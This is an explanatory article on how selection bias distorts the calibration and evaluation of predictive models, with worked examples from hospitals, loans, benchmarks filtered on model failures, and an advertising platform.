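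S_YA can also make the outcome look almost equally common in groups whose true prevalences differ. In the simulated population, about 30 per cent of group 0 and 50 per cent of group 1 have the outcome, but among the cases that S_YA selects, the figures are 21 and 24 per cent.

The results for S_X need more care because the formula for its chance of selection reaches zero when X is 2.5 or −2.5 and is negative beyond those values. If the code follows the printed formula, no case with |X| above 2.5 can enter the training data. This would exclude about 31 per cent of group 0 but only 1 per cent of group 1. Positivity would therefore fail, mostly in group 0, in the panel meant to show that selection on covariates does no harm.

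Nearly all the excluded cases in group 0 have X below −2.5 and a true risk below 0.24, with an average of 0.19. A tree-based model predicts a constant beyond the range of its training data, so the group-aware model would probably give all of them about 0.25, the risk just inside that range. Scores at the bottom of group 0's curve should be about 0.06 too high. This error would come from the missing cases and wouldn't contradict the table. It is small only because the true risk changes slowly in this region. If the risk had risen steeply beyond −2.5, the same formula could have produced a large error.

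The group-blind curves for S_X show miscalibration within groups mainly because the groups have different risks at the same X. Selection contributes little to it because selection depends only on X. A group-blind Bayes-optimal model therefore learns the same scores as it would from complete data, except in the excluded region.

The simulation covers three of the seven mechanisms, with one feature and one kind of group difference. It confirms that the predicted errors appear when a flexible model learns from a large sample. It doesn't test selection on X and Y together, or any mechanism under covariate shift or label shift, so those rows rest on the mathematical argument.

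### Selection on the outcome and a covariate

When selection depends on Y and X, the shift in the log-odds varies with the features. Kundu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *A Doubly Robust Framework for Addressing Outcome-Dependent Selection Bias*, write this shift as log r(x), where r(x) is the selection ratio at x. If log r(x) is linear in x, logistic regression still fits the selected data, but the slope of log r(x) is added to the regression's slope. For example, if each extra decade of age halves the selection ratio, the regression understates the effect of a decade on the log-odds by log 2. If log r(x) is curved, ordinary logistic regression no longer has the right form.

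This also bends the calibration curve. In the earlier study, the selection ratio is 10 up to age 65 and 5 above, so a score of 0.5 means true odds of 1 to 10 (9 per cent) for a younger patient and 1 to 5 (17 per cent) for an older one. If most low scores belong to younger patients and most high scores to older ones, the curve follows a ratio of 10 at low scores and moves towards a ratio of 5 as scores rise, so no single correction to the intercept can repair it.

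The groups can also end up with different curves even though the hospital ignored where people live. If 80 per cent of villagers with a score of 0.5 are over 65, then 15 per cent of villagers with that score have pneumonia. If 20 per cent of townspeople with that score are over 65, then 11 per cent of townspeople with that score have pneumonia. Sufficiency therefore fails, even if age carries the same risk in both places.

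Pooling data from several clinics can also produce a ratio that varies with the features. Kundu and colleagues study the Michigan Genomics Initiative, which has recruited over 100,000 people through at least six specialised clinics, including ones for diabetes and mental health. If clinics recruit independently, a person's chance of entering the pooled data is one minus the product of their chances of being missed by each clinic.

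Suppose a surgical clinic recruits 20 per cent of people with cancer and 2 per cent of everyone else, and a diabetes clinic recruits 30 per cent of people with diabetes, whether or not they have cancer. The ratio of the recruitment rate among people with cancer to the rate among people without it is constant within each clinic, at 10 for the surgical clinic and 1 for the diabetes clinic. In the pooled data, the ratio is 10 for people without diabetes but (1 − 0.8 × 0.7)/(1 − 0.98 × 0.7) = 1.4 for people with diabetes. If everyone's true risk of cancer is 5 per cent, a model fitted to the pooled data will estimate the risk at 34 per cent for people without diabetes and 7 per cent for people with it, so diabetes will appear to protect against cancer.

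Kundu and colleagues use a national survey to estimate each clinic's chance of recruiting a given person, and they weight the records accordingly. They add a second model that uses the variables driving selection to predict what a record would contribute to the regression. The estimates are then right if either model is right. In simulations where the selection model was wrong, the method had as little as one-sixth the relative bias of the best method that used weights alone. But the survey must record the disease and the other variables that drive selection, and the clinics must recruit independently given those variables. They warn that independence can fail if something unrecorded, such as access to healthcare, affects recruitment at several clinics.

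### Two-phase case-control studies

Some researchers deliberately select on both an outcome and a covariate. Krautenbacher and colleagues describe the two-phase case-control study, which enrols extra people with a rare disease and extra people with a rare exposure, because an ordinary sample would contain hardly anyone with both. Suppose 2,000 of the 100,000 residents with a long-lasting cough have worked in a mine. In the first phase, the hospital records who has tuberculosis and who has been a miner. In the second, it runs expensive blood tests on 100 people from each of the four strata.

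| Stratum | In the district | In the study | Chance of selection | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miners with tuberculosis | 100 | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| Miners without it | 1,900 | 100 | 0.053 | 19 |
| Others with tuberculosis | 900 | 100 | 0.11 | 9 |
| Others without it | 97,100 | 100 | 0.0010 | 971 |

Five per cent of miners and 0.9 per cent of other people have tuberculosis. In the study, half of each group has it, so mining appears to make no difference. The selection ratio is 19 for miners and 108 for everyone else. If the model uses mining as an input, dividing each person's predicted odds by their group's ratio restores the true risks. Subtracting a single number from the intercept would still leave miners and others with the same average predicted risk.

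Weighting also works, and the model then does not need mining as an input. Each stratum's weight in the table is the largest selection chance divided by that stratum's own chance. With these weights, the 400 records represent all 100,000 residents. However, the estimates are less precise, because the 100 people who have neither tuberculosis nor a history of mining carry 97 per cent of the total weight, which reduces the effective sample size from 400 to 106.

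Krautenbacher and colleagues compared ways to use such weights in machine learning. The simplest is to repeat each record as many times as its weight, but this distorts how the features vary and correlate within a stratum. Other methods draw repeated weighted samples and average the models fitted to them. The researchers' own method, parametric inverse-probability bagging, draws artificial cases from a distribution fitted to each stratum, so it depends on the assumed distribution being roughly right. It was the only correction that improved random forests. For the other classifiers, correction mostly helped and the choice of method mattered little.

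### Factorizable joint shift

Selection on both X and Y is easier to correct under factorizable joint shift, where the chance of selection is a product g(x) × b(y). The selection ratio is then a constant, k = b(1)/b(0), as it is with selection on Y alone. Tasche applied this assumption to selection, after He and colleagues proposed it as a generalisation of covariate shift and prior probability shift.

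But the usual formula for prior correction no longer gives the right k. The X-ray clinic up two flights of stairs, for example, saw 900 of the 1,000 younger residents and 100 of the 1,000 older ones. Suppose it keeps the records of everyone with pneumonia but loses half of the other records.

| Age | Records with pneumonia | Records without | Learned risk | True risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 75 | 90 | 405 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
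| 75 or older | 50 | 25 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The true ratio is 2, because people with pneumonia are twice as likely to stay in the records. Prior correction compares the odds of pneumonia in the records, 140/430, with the odds in the district, 600/1,400, which gives a ratio of 0.76. Dividing the predicted odds by 0.76 raises the predicted risks to 0.23 and 0.72, making both less accurate. The formula fails because it works only if selection on the outcome explains the whole difference in prevalence, and here the stairs also kept out many older patients.

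Tasche gives equations for finding the right constant when the prevalence in the target population is known. In the binary case, this means choosing k so that the average corrected risk across the target population equals that prevalence. With k = 2, the corrected risks are 0.10 and 0.50. Half the residents are in each age band, so the average is 0.30, the district's true rate. The hospital therefore needs the residents' ages as well as the prevalence.

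If the prevalence is unknown, the ages alone can't determine k. Tasche proves that in the binary case every prevalence between 0 and 1 has its own matching constant, provided that the features carry some information about the outcome but never determine it completely. The average corrected risk at the clinic is 0.42 with k = 1 and 0.30 with k = 2, and the unlabelled data can't show which is right. He et al. had proposed a method for estimating this kind of shift without target labels, but Tasche argues that the method tends towards covariate shift (k = 1) because that assumption is implicit in its objective.

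Some values of k are impossible because they imply selection chances above 100 per cent. If k were 4, only 53 younger residents would have had pneumonia, but the clinic has records of 90. Checking every stratum in this way limits k to between about 0.15 and 2.25, which corresponds to a prevalence between 28 and 76 per cent. Tasche adds that if none of the solutions for a known prevalence passes this check, the factorization must be wrong.

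The phone survey doesn't factorize across the district, because its ratio is 0.625 in the town and 0.3125 in the villages. It does factorize within each place, so the hospital can apply Tasche's method separately in the town and the villages, using each place's prevalence and its residents' features.

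## Selection in the test data

Developers usually test a model on cases from the same records as its training data, so selection affects the test as well. Suppose 200 patients in a district have the same features and a true pneumonia risk of 0.5. The hospital's records include all 100 patients without pneumonia but only 50 of the 100 with it, so the pneumonia rate in the records is 50/150, or one third. A Bayes-optimal model gives these patients a score of 0.50 if trained on the whole district and 0.33 if trained on the records.

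| Training data | Test data | Score | Rate in the test | How the model looks | In use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| District | District | 0.50 | 0.50 | Calibrated | Right |
| District | Records | 0.50 | 0.33 | Too high | Right |
| Records | District | 0.33 | 0.50 | Too low | Too low |
| Records | Records | 0.33 | 0.33 | Calibrated | Too low |

A selected test set can make an accurate model look wrong or hide the errors of a flawed one, as in the earlier example of admitted patients. If the hospital recalibrated the accurate model on its own records, it would lower a correct score of 0.50 to 0.33.

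The training and test data may also have different selection ratios. By the odds identity, if both ratios are constant, the odds of the outcome in the test data equal the odds implied by the score times k_test/k_train. Suppose patients with pneumonia were twice as likely as others to be kept in the training data (a ratio of 2), but half as likely in the test data (0.5). The same patients would score 0.67, and their observed rate in the test data would be 0.33. The predicted odds would look four times too high, when in the district they are only twice too high. If the two ratios are equal, they cancel and the test shows no error.

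### Five ways to select a test set

Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen (2022), in *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates*, simulated a sound model on selected test data. They drew 10,000 cases with two features, each spread evenly between −2 and 2, and set the true log-odds of the outcome to the sum of the two features. Their model returned exactly the true probability, so none of the errors could come from poor fitting. They then kept the outcomes of only some cases, using five mechanisms:

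- Random selection keeps half of all cases.
- Selection of hard cases always keeps a case with a risk of 0.5, and keeps others less often the closer their risk is to 0 or 1.
- Selection of easy cases favours risks close to 0 or 1.
- Selection of negatives keeps every case without the outcome and half of those with it.
- Selection of positives keeps every case with the outcome and half of those without it.

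They flagged cases with a score above 0.5. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the outcome that the model flags, and specificity is the share of cases without it that the model clears. Precision is the share of flagged cases that have the outcome. The AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against sensitivity. Random selection changed none of the metrics and only made them less precise. The other four mechanisms gave these results:

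| Metric | Conditions on | All cases | Hard | Easy | Negatives | Positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Outcome | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Specificity | Outcome | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| AUROC | Outcome | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Precision | Flag | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| AUPRC | Both | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Accuracy | Nothing | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
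| Calibration plot | Score | Correct | Correct | Correct | Scores look too high | Scores look too low |

### Why each metric reacts as it does

Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC depend only on how scores are distributed among cases with the outcome and among cases without it. If selection depends on the outcome alone, the selected cases in each group are a random sample of that group, so the score distributions and these three metrics don't change. Selection on the features does change the distributions. Keeping hard cases leaves mostly cases with scores near 0.5, which the model cannot rank well because their true risks are so similar.

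A calibration plot shows how often the outcome occurs at each score. Selection on the features does not change that frequency if each score is the true risk, but selection on the outcome multiplies its odds by the selection ratio. Precision is also a probability of the outcome, so selection on the outcome multiplies its odds by the same ratio. A precision of 0.75 means odds of 3 to 1. Halving these odds gives a precision of 0.60, and doubling them gives 0.86, close to the simulated values of 0.61 and 0.86.

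Precision also changes under selection on the features because it pools all cases that score above the threshold. For a calibrated model, it equals the average score of the flagged cases. If selection keeps the hard cases, most of the remaining flagged cases have scores just above 0.5, so precision falls.

Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by how common each outcome is. Corbin and colleagues point out that accuracy did not change under selection on the outcome only because sensitivity and specificity happened to be equal. With a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6, accuracy would fall from 0.75 to 0.70 if selection favoured negatives and rise to 0.80 if it favoured positives.

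A model that guesses at random has an AUPRC equal to the prevalence, which was 0.50 in the full data, 0.33 when selection favoured negatives and 0.67 when it favoured positives. In Corbin and colleagues' results, the AUPRC was above this baseline by 0.33 in the full data, 0.40 when selection favoured negatives and 0.23 when it favoured positives. These differences don't support their statement that performance relative to the baseline remained stable. Subtracting the baseline therefore doesn't make AUPRCs from differently selected data comparable.

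Calibration is less robust to selection on the features than this simulation suggests, because the simulated model was perfect. Suppose the district hospital uses a model that leaves out age and predicts the district's true average risk, 0.30, for everyone. At the X-ray clinic up two flights of stairs, only 14 per cent of patients have pneumonia, so the model's predictions there would be more than twice the observed rate.

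When selection depends on both outcome and group, sensitivity remains correct within each group but can be wrong for the groups combined. Suppose a model finds 80 per cent of pneumonia cases in the town and 60 per cent in the villages, and the town has as many cases as the villages combined. The true overall sensitivity is 70 per cent. Among people with pneumonia, half of those in the town answered the phone survey, but only a quarter of those in the villages did. Townspeople therefore make up two thirds of the cases in the data, and the measured sensitivity is 73 per cent.

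### Weighted test metrics

Inverse probability weighting can correct a test in the same way as it corrects training data. If mᵢ is a case's contribution to the metric, such as 1 for a correct classification and 0 for an error, the weighted estimate is

Σ(mᵢ/pᵢ) / Σ(1/pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the case's chance of selection. In the opening example, each patient with pneumonia gets a weight of 2 and each of the others a weight of 1, so the 50 and 100 selected patients count equally and the rate returns to 0.50. The AUROC compares pairs of cases, so each pair counts by the product of its two weights.

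In the simulation, weighting recovered every metric under all five mechanisms. Corbin and colleagues had chosen the selection probabilities themselves, but a hospital would have to estimate them, and would need outside information such as the prevalence if selection depends on the outcome. Weighting also makes the estimates less certain. The 95 per cent interval for the AUROC was 0.83 to 0.84 with all the data, but 0.80 to 0.87 when selection left mostly hard cases in the test data.

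The weights must account for every selection step. Ulichney and Coston used intensive-care records in which a patient's outcome is known only if a clinician ordered the relevant laboratory test. In one experiment, they made older patients both at higher risk and less likely to have a recorded outcome. Estimates of how the model would perform in use could be wrong if the method corrected only for the difference between hospitals, corrected only for the missing outcomes, or simply combined the two corrections.

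Researchers in diagnostic medicine have long studied a closely related problem called verification bias, which arises when only some patients in a study of a diagnostic test receive the definitive examination. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites Begg and Greenes's 1983 work on it.

### A model that removes its own test cases

Using a model can also affect which data are later available to test it. Corbin and colleagues trained three models on records from Stanford's hospitals and clinics to predict whether haematocrit, troponin I and sodium tests would come back abnormal. For each test, they used 40,000 orders from 2015 to 2018 to train the model, 10,000 from 2019 to choose the best version and 10,000 from 2020 to evaluate it.

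They then simulated the use of the models to reduce unnecessary testing. When a doctor orders a test whose result the model predicts with near certainty, an alert suggests cancelling it. If the doctor cancels the test, there is no result to record. This removes the cases that are easiest to predict, so the remaining results come mostly from hard cases and the measured AUROC falls. In the simulations it fell by up to 20 per cent, although the models had not changed. A hospital that monitored only the recorded results might therefore withdraw a model that was working as intended.

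Weighting alone can't solve this. If doctors followed every alert, the easiest cases would have no chance of selection, so positivity would fail. If doctors ignored some alerts, their reasons would probably depend on things missing from the records, so the hospital couldn't calculate the right weights.

Corbin and colleagues propose withholding a random share of alerts. If the system withholds 5 per cent, one in 20 of the orders that qualify for an alert goes ahead as usual, and its result gets a weight of 20. Orders that don't qualify get a weight of 1. The hospital leaves out the results of tests that doctors ordered despite an alert. Selection then depends only on the model's score and a random number, so the hospital knows each order's exact probability of selection.

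In 1,000 simulations at each setting, the weighted AUROC matched the true AUROC on average at every alert threshold and withholding rate, but the estimates varied more as withholding became rarer. To see why, suppose 4,000 of 10,000 orders qualify for an alert.

| Alerts withheld | Qualifying tests that go ahead | Weight of each | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2,000 | 2 | 7,143 |
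| 5% | 200 | 20 | 1,163 |
| 1% | 40 | 100 | 246 |

At a rate of 1 per cent, 40 results represent 4,000 orders, so a few unusual ones can change the estimate considerably. A higher rate gives a more reliable test of the model but means more unnecessary blood samples.

Some interventions change the outcome itself, unlike cancelling a blood test, which only hides the result. For example, a warning can lead to treatment that prevents a death. *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention* (2025) explains that testing a model on all patients then mixes its performance with the effect of treatment, while testing it only on untreated patients introduces selection bias. Weighting the data can help if who gets treated is partly random. A hospital could also pause the intervention for a while. Alternatively, it could run a randomised trial, which avoids the selection bias without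 reducing the number of patients treated.

### Benchmarks built from questions that models failed

Developers of language models test them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. Some benchmarks include only questions that certain models answered wrongly. In the terms used so far, a question is a case, Y is 1 if the model being tested answers it correctly, and R is that model's stated confidence in its answer. Filtering the questions this way selects on the outcome for the models used in the filtering, and on another model's outcome for any other model.

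*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 2,500 expert-level questions chosen in this way. An exact-answer question passed only if every model on a panel of four, or six for text-only questions, got it wrong. A multiple-choice question passed if at most one model answered it correctly. Contributors made over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this check and went to human reviewers. The calibration error here is the root mean square gap between confidence and accuracy. The May 2026 figures come from Scale AI, by way of the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*.

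| Model | On the panel | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 2.7% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 4.1% | 84% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Yes | 4.6% | 88% |
| o1 | Yes | 8.0% | 83% |
| Grok 2 | No | 3.0% | 87% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | No | 6.6% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, May 2026 | No | 44.3% | 38% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, May 2026 | No | 46.4% | 51% |

Phan and colleagues say the low accuracy is "partially by design". The panel models score above zero because they don't give the same answer every time and sometimes guess correctly. The researchers also warn that small improvements near zero are weak evidence of progress.

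The paper interprets the calibration errors more boldly, as a sign that models fail to recognise when a question exceeds their abilities. The odds identity suggests more caution, though the paper does not make this argument. Suppose a model states 80 per cent confidence on each of 1,000 candidate questions and answers 800 correctly, so it is perfectly calibrated on them. The benchmark keeps only the 200 it got wrong. If the model always repeats its answers, its accuracy on the benchmark is zero and its calibration error is 80 per cent. If its errors were pure chance, it would get 80 per cent right on a second try and its calibration error would be zero. Real models fall between these extremes.

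A model with more varied confidence would have a lower calibration error on the benchmark, but the error would still be large. If the model were calibrated, always repeated its answers, and had confidence spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, its calibration error on the questions it failed would be √(1/6), or 41 per cent. The panel's errors of 83 to 89 per cent are much larger, so these models may well be overconfident in general. To find out, researchers would also need the models' stated confidence on the rejected questions. The measured overconfidence applies to people who ask questions like those in the benchmark, but it doesn't show how far to trust the same models on other questions.

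The same effect is weaker for later models. Suppose a new model also states 80 per cent confidence on 1,000 candidate questions and gets 800 right. The old panel failed 150 of those 800 and 100 of the other 200, so 250 questions are kept. The selection ratio is (150/800)/(100/200), or 0.375. The new model's accuracy on the kept questions is 60 per cent, so it looks overconfident by 20 points. It would stay calibrated only if, at a given level of confidence, its chance of success were unrelated to whether the panel failed. The errors of 38 and 51 per cent in May 2026 therefore combine actual overconfidence with the effect of selection, in unknown proportions.

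*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) points out that calibration error is also a poor measure of how often a model makes things up. A model that is always wrong and always states 0 per cent confidence has a calibration error of zero.

### Which models the filter penalises

Filtering also distorts comparisons between models. Some benchmarks drop questions that enough models on a panel solve. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, shows that including a model on the panel can never raise its score if the benchmark scores the same answers it used for filtering. The model's answer affects the filter only when the other models' results leave a question one solve short of being dropped. The filter then drops the question if the model solved it and keeps it if the model failed.

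The size of the penalty depends on the panel. In Li's experiments with random panels on the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, a member lost 4.07 percentage points on a panel of eight but only 0.39 on a panel of 96. With panels of eight, members still lost 1.24 points when Li scored their answers to a differently worded version of the tasks instead of the answers used in the vote. When half the panel came from one line of models, other models from that line lost about 0.66 points relative to a more varied panel. Li recommends reporting results for panel members and related models separately from those for other models.

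These penalties are modest, but a filter based on a single model can do more harm. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) filtered four language benchmarks with each of 18 models in turn. Stronger filtering models generally made the remaining questions harder for all the tested models, but the rankings became unstable. When a tested model and the filter shared the same pretrained base, the tested model usually fell several places and never rose. Similarly, TruthfulQA's developers used a version of GPT-3 to discard questions it answered correctly. According to *Benchmark Inflation* (2024), GPT-3 models do significantly better on the TruthfulQA questions that did not go through this filter.

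Comparing panel members with later models can therefore exaggerate progress. Even a new model with the same overall ability as a panel member would tend to score higher, because it would fail on partly different questions.

Filtering out questions that models answer correctly also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that gives the right answer to such a question is marked wrong and the question stays in. If 2 per cent of candidate questions have a wrong key and models solve 80 per cent of the rest, wrong keys make up 9 per cent of the questions that remain. Phang and colleagues found that stronger filters left more questions on which human annotators disagreed. In Humanity's Last Exam, experts disagreed with an estimated 15.4 per cent of the public answers even after audits and corrections. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) found wrong or unphysical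 reference answers in 16 of 99 physics questions. When a model answers such a question correctly and confidently, its measured accuracy falls and it looks overconfident.

### A milder filter

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) used a much weaker filter to collect 544 questions that people find easy. The researchers kept an original question if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four tries, and used seven models for variants. Under this rule, the weaker models determine whether most questions are kept. A model that fails 1 per cent of the time has a 4 per cent chance of failing at least once in four tries, while one that fails 20 per cent of the time has a 59 per cent chance.

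The five panel members with published scores answered 60 to 85 per cent of the final questions correctly on a single try. Six other models of the previous generation scored 67 to 87 per cent, so any penalty for being on the panel is small enough that differences in ability could hide it. The 18 main models, 16 of which came out after data collection, scored 69 to 98 per cent. Even the best score probably understates how well that model handles simple questions in general, because the benchmark leaves out every question that the whole panel answered reliably. Kelly and colleagues therefore describe the benchmark as a set of blind spots, not a sample of everyday questions.

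The researchers checked how often models expressed doubt in their wrong answers, though they did not measure stated confidence. Anthropic's models expressed doubt on 39 per cent of the prompts they failed, compared with 14 per cent for Google's and 7 per cent for OpenAI's. This is again selection on the outcome. As the researchers acknowledge, they did not label correct answers, so they can't say whether any of these models express more doubt when they are wrong than when they are right.

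The human baseline has the opposite bias. Four people answered each of 315 original questions, with an average accuracy of 80.3 per cent. The researchers then dropped every question that fewer than three people had solved, and reported an accuracy of 90.8 per cent on the final set. Based on the reported counts, dropping those questions accounts for the whole increase. Some of them were probably harder, but others may have been dropped because two people made chance mistakes. If every question were equally hard and each person had an 80 per cent chance of solving it, the same rule would raise measured accuracy to 87.5 per cent, although new participants would still average 80 per cent on the remaining questions.

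## Selection by decisions that use information the model lacks

A bank learns whether an applicant repays a loan only if it grants the loan, and a hospital learns a test result only if a doctor orders the test. Such data have selective labels, meaning that someone's decision determines which cases have a recorded outcome. Lakkaraju and colleagues described the problem under this name in a 2017 paper on bail. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that a detained defendant cannot fail to appear for trial. The records therefore don't show what that person would have done if released.

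The bank still knows X for the people it rejected, but loan officers, judges and doctors often know things that are never recorded. Applicants make choices too, and Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022) note in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* that whether someone accepts a loan may depend on an offer from another lender. D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that, as a result, developers must test a new system on data collected under the system they want to improve.

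### How hidden information makes selection depend on the outcome

Suppose 1,000 loan applicants have the same recorded features, and a calibrated model gives them all a default risk of 0.5. Half have secure jobs and a true risk of 0.2, while the other half expect to lose their jobs and have a true risk of 0.8. The model has no information about job security, but a loan officer learns about it in the interview and approves 90 per cent of the applicants with secure jobs and 30 per cent of the others.

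| | Secure job | Insecure job | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Would default if approved | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| Approved | 450 | 150 | 600 |
| Approved and defaulted | 90 | 120 | 210 |

Of the 600 approved applicants, 210 default, or 35 per cent. The calibrated score of 0.5 is 15 points too high for them.

The officer didn't know who would default, but approved 42 per cent of the people who would (210 of 500) and 78 per cent of the others (390 of 500). The selection ratio is therefore 0.54, even among people with identical recorded features. Weighting by those features can't correct this, because all 600 approved applicants would get the same weight. Adding the missing information to the model would solve the problem, as with the unrecorded chest pain in the earlier example.

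### The survivor covariance identity

Somani, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Funnel*, derive an identity that gives the size of this effect. Call the cases that pass a selection step survivors, and let e = Y − R be the error for one case, so a negative average means that the scores are too high. Within one score bin:

1. The product e × S equals e for a survivor and 0 for everyone else, so its average is E[e × S] = P(S = 1) × E[e | S = 1].
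2. By definition, Cov(e, S) = E[e × S] − E[e] × P(S = 1).
3. Substituting the first line into the second gives Cov(e, S) = P(S = 1) × (E[e | S = 1] − E[e]).
4. Dividing by P(S = 1) and rearranging gives

E[e | S = 1] = E[e] + Cov(e, S) / P(S = 1)

Within a score bin, the average error among survivors minus the average error before selection equals the covariance of error and survival divided by the survival rate. This holds whether or not the score was calibrated, as long as some cases in the bin survive.

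For the loan applicants, the error e is 0.5 for a person who would default and −0.5 for anyone else, so E[e] is 0. The covariance of e and S is therefore the average of e × S, which is (210 × 0.5 − 390 × 0.5)/1,000 = −0.09. Dividing by the survival rate of 0.6 gives −0.15, the 15 points found above.

### Inherited error, composition shift and residual shift

Somani and colleagues then average over all bins. Let p be a bin's share of cases before selection and p′ its share of survivors, and let ē and ē′ be the bin's average errors before and after selection. The average error among survivors is the sum of three terms:

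| Term | Formula | Source of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited error | Σ p ē | The scores were already wrong before selection |
| Composition shift | Σ (p′ − p) ē | Selection changes how many cases fall in each bin |
| Residual shift | Σ p′ (ē′ − ē) | Selection keeps cases whose outcomes differ from their bin's average |

Suppose the bank has another 1,000 applicants with a score of 0.10 and a true default rate of 0.12, and approves 900 of them at random. Each bin holds half the applicants before selection, but the low-risk bin holds 60 per cent of those approved. The inherited error is 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01, the composition shift is 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, and the residual shift is 0.4 × (−0.15) = −0.06. They sum to −0.048, so scores among approved applicants are almost 5 percentage points too high on average.

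Recalibrating the model on all applicants would remove the first two terms, which both come from the error of 0.02 in the low-risk bin. It would leave the residual shift, because the score of 0.5 was already correct across all applicants who received it. The terms describe average error, in which opposite errors in different bins can cancel, rather than the ECE.

A calibrated score stays calibrated among survivors if and only if error and survival are uncorrelated at every score. Somani and colleagues give three conditions that ensure this:

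- Selection depends only on the score and chance, as when a system keeps the ten highest-scoring cases.
- Selection depends only on X and chance, and the score equals P(Y = 1 | X).
- More generally, survival carries no information about the outcome once the score is known.

The second condition requires more than calibration, which is why the model that gave everyone the district's average risk was wrong at the X-ray clinic.

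### An advertising system

Somani and colleagues studied a sponsored-search platform at Microsoft. A model estimates the probability that an advertisement is relevant to a search, later filters remove some advertisements, and the rest enter an auction that uses these estimates. The relevance labels came from judgements under a written rubric and did not depend on whether anyone saw the advertisement, so the researchers could measure calibration before and after filtering.

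In two regions, the ECE was 1.56 and 1.85 percentage points before filtering and 7.84 and 8.09 afterwards, although the model had not changed. The initial error may be mostly noise. With 25,000 advertisements in 50 bins, even a perfectly calibrated score would have an expected ECE of about 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points if relevance rates were between 50 and 90 per cent.

Residual shift accounted for almost all of the change. The figures here are percentage points, and small discrepancies in the sums come from rounding.

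| Region | Inherited error | Composition shift | Residual shift | Average error after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.1 | +0.2 | −7.5 | −7.3 |
| 2 | −0.8 | −0.1 | −7.0 | −7.8 |

Among advertisements with similar scores, the filters tended to keep the less relevant ones. This decomposition shows that the error arises at the filtering stage, but not which information causes it.

The researchers then fitted a correction to about 500,000 labelled advertisements that had survived filtering in an earlier week. They used isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting non-decreasing curve from old scores to new ones. In a 20-day randomised test on 5 per cent of searches, the correction reduced the ECE before the auction by 60 per cent in one region and 71 per cent in the other, to 314 and 234 basis points. Among the advertisements that users saw, the ECE fell by 63 and 80 per cent.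 The platform showed 3.1 and 9.2 per cent fewer advertisements, users clicked on them slightly more often, and revenue did not change significantly.

Such a correction needs regular refitting, because correcting the scores changes which advertisements pass the later thresholds. Somani and colleagues cite earlier work showing that repeated recalibration on auction winners can fail to converge, because each correction changes which advertisements win.

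### Replays on public data

Somani and colleagues tested the mechanism on other data by simulating selection in two public data sets, KuaiRand (6.7 million video recommendations) and Criteo (16.5 million advertisements). One model predicted the chance of a click, and a second predicted a different outcome, either a long viewing or a purchase. The simulation kept 10 per cent of cases, favouring those that the second model scored either highest or lowest. In half the runs, both models used the same features, and in the other half the click model lacked some of them, such as the user's history.

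| Data | Click model lacks features | Predictions favoured | Change in average error | ECE among survivors | ECE after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KuaiRand | No | Highest | +41 | 90 | 83 |
| KuaiRand | No | Lowest | +50 | 71 | 53 |
| KuaiRand | Yes | Highest | +88 | 121 | 91 |
| KuaiRand | Yes | Lowest | +38 | 64 | 56 |
| Criteo | No | Highest | +39 | 92 | 72 |
| Criteo | No | Lowest | +81 | 97 | 54 |
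| Criteo | Yes | Highest | +680 | 685 | 70 |
| Criteo | Yes | Lowest | −770 | 768 | 53 |

In the replays, hidden information produced a large calibration error only on Criteo. On KuaiRand, withholding features made little difference, and in one of the two comparisons the error was smaller with features withheld. The size of the error depends on how well the hidden features predict the outcome among cases with the same score, and on how strongly selection uses them.

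### Who benefits from a fit to survivors

A correction fitted to the approved loan applicants would lower the score from 0.50 to 0.35, which matches the default rate among the 600 people the officer approved. The corrected score is 15 percentage points too low for all 1,000 applicants together. Of the 400 rejected applicants, 290 would have defaulted, so for them it is 37.5 percentage points too low.

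The advertising platform avoids this problem because it uses the corrected scores after the filters have run. A bank usually needs a score for every applicant before anyone decides on the application. It also doesn't know the errors for the people it rejected, so it can't calculate the covariance in the identity unless it learns about those errors in some other way.

### Bounds on the missing labels

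The most cautious approach assumes nothing about the missing labels. The bank knows of 210 defaults among the 1,000 applicants. If none of the 400 rejected people would have defaulted, the default rate is 21 per cent, and if all of them would have, it is 61 per cent. The true rate, 50 per cent, must lie within this range, but such ranges are often too wide to help with a decision.

Rambachan and colleagues narrow the range by assuming a limit on how much rejected applicants can differ from approved ones. For example, a bank might assume that rejected applicants are between one and two times as likely to default as approved applicants with the same features. The default rate among rejected applicants is then between 35 and 70 per cent, which puts the overall rate between 35 and 49 per cent. The true overall rate is slightly above this range, because the rejected applicants in the example are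 2.07 times as likely to default. The bank could not have learned from its own data that a limit of two was too low.

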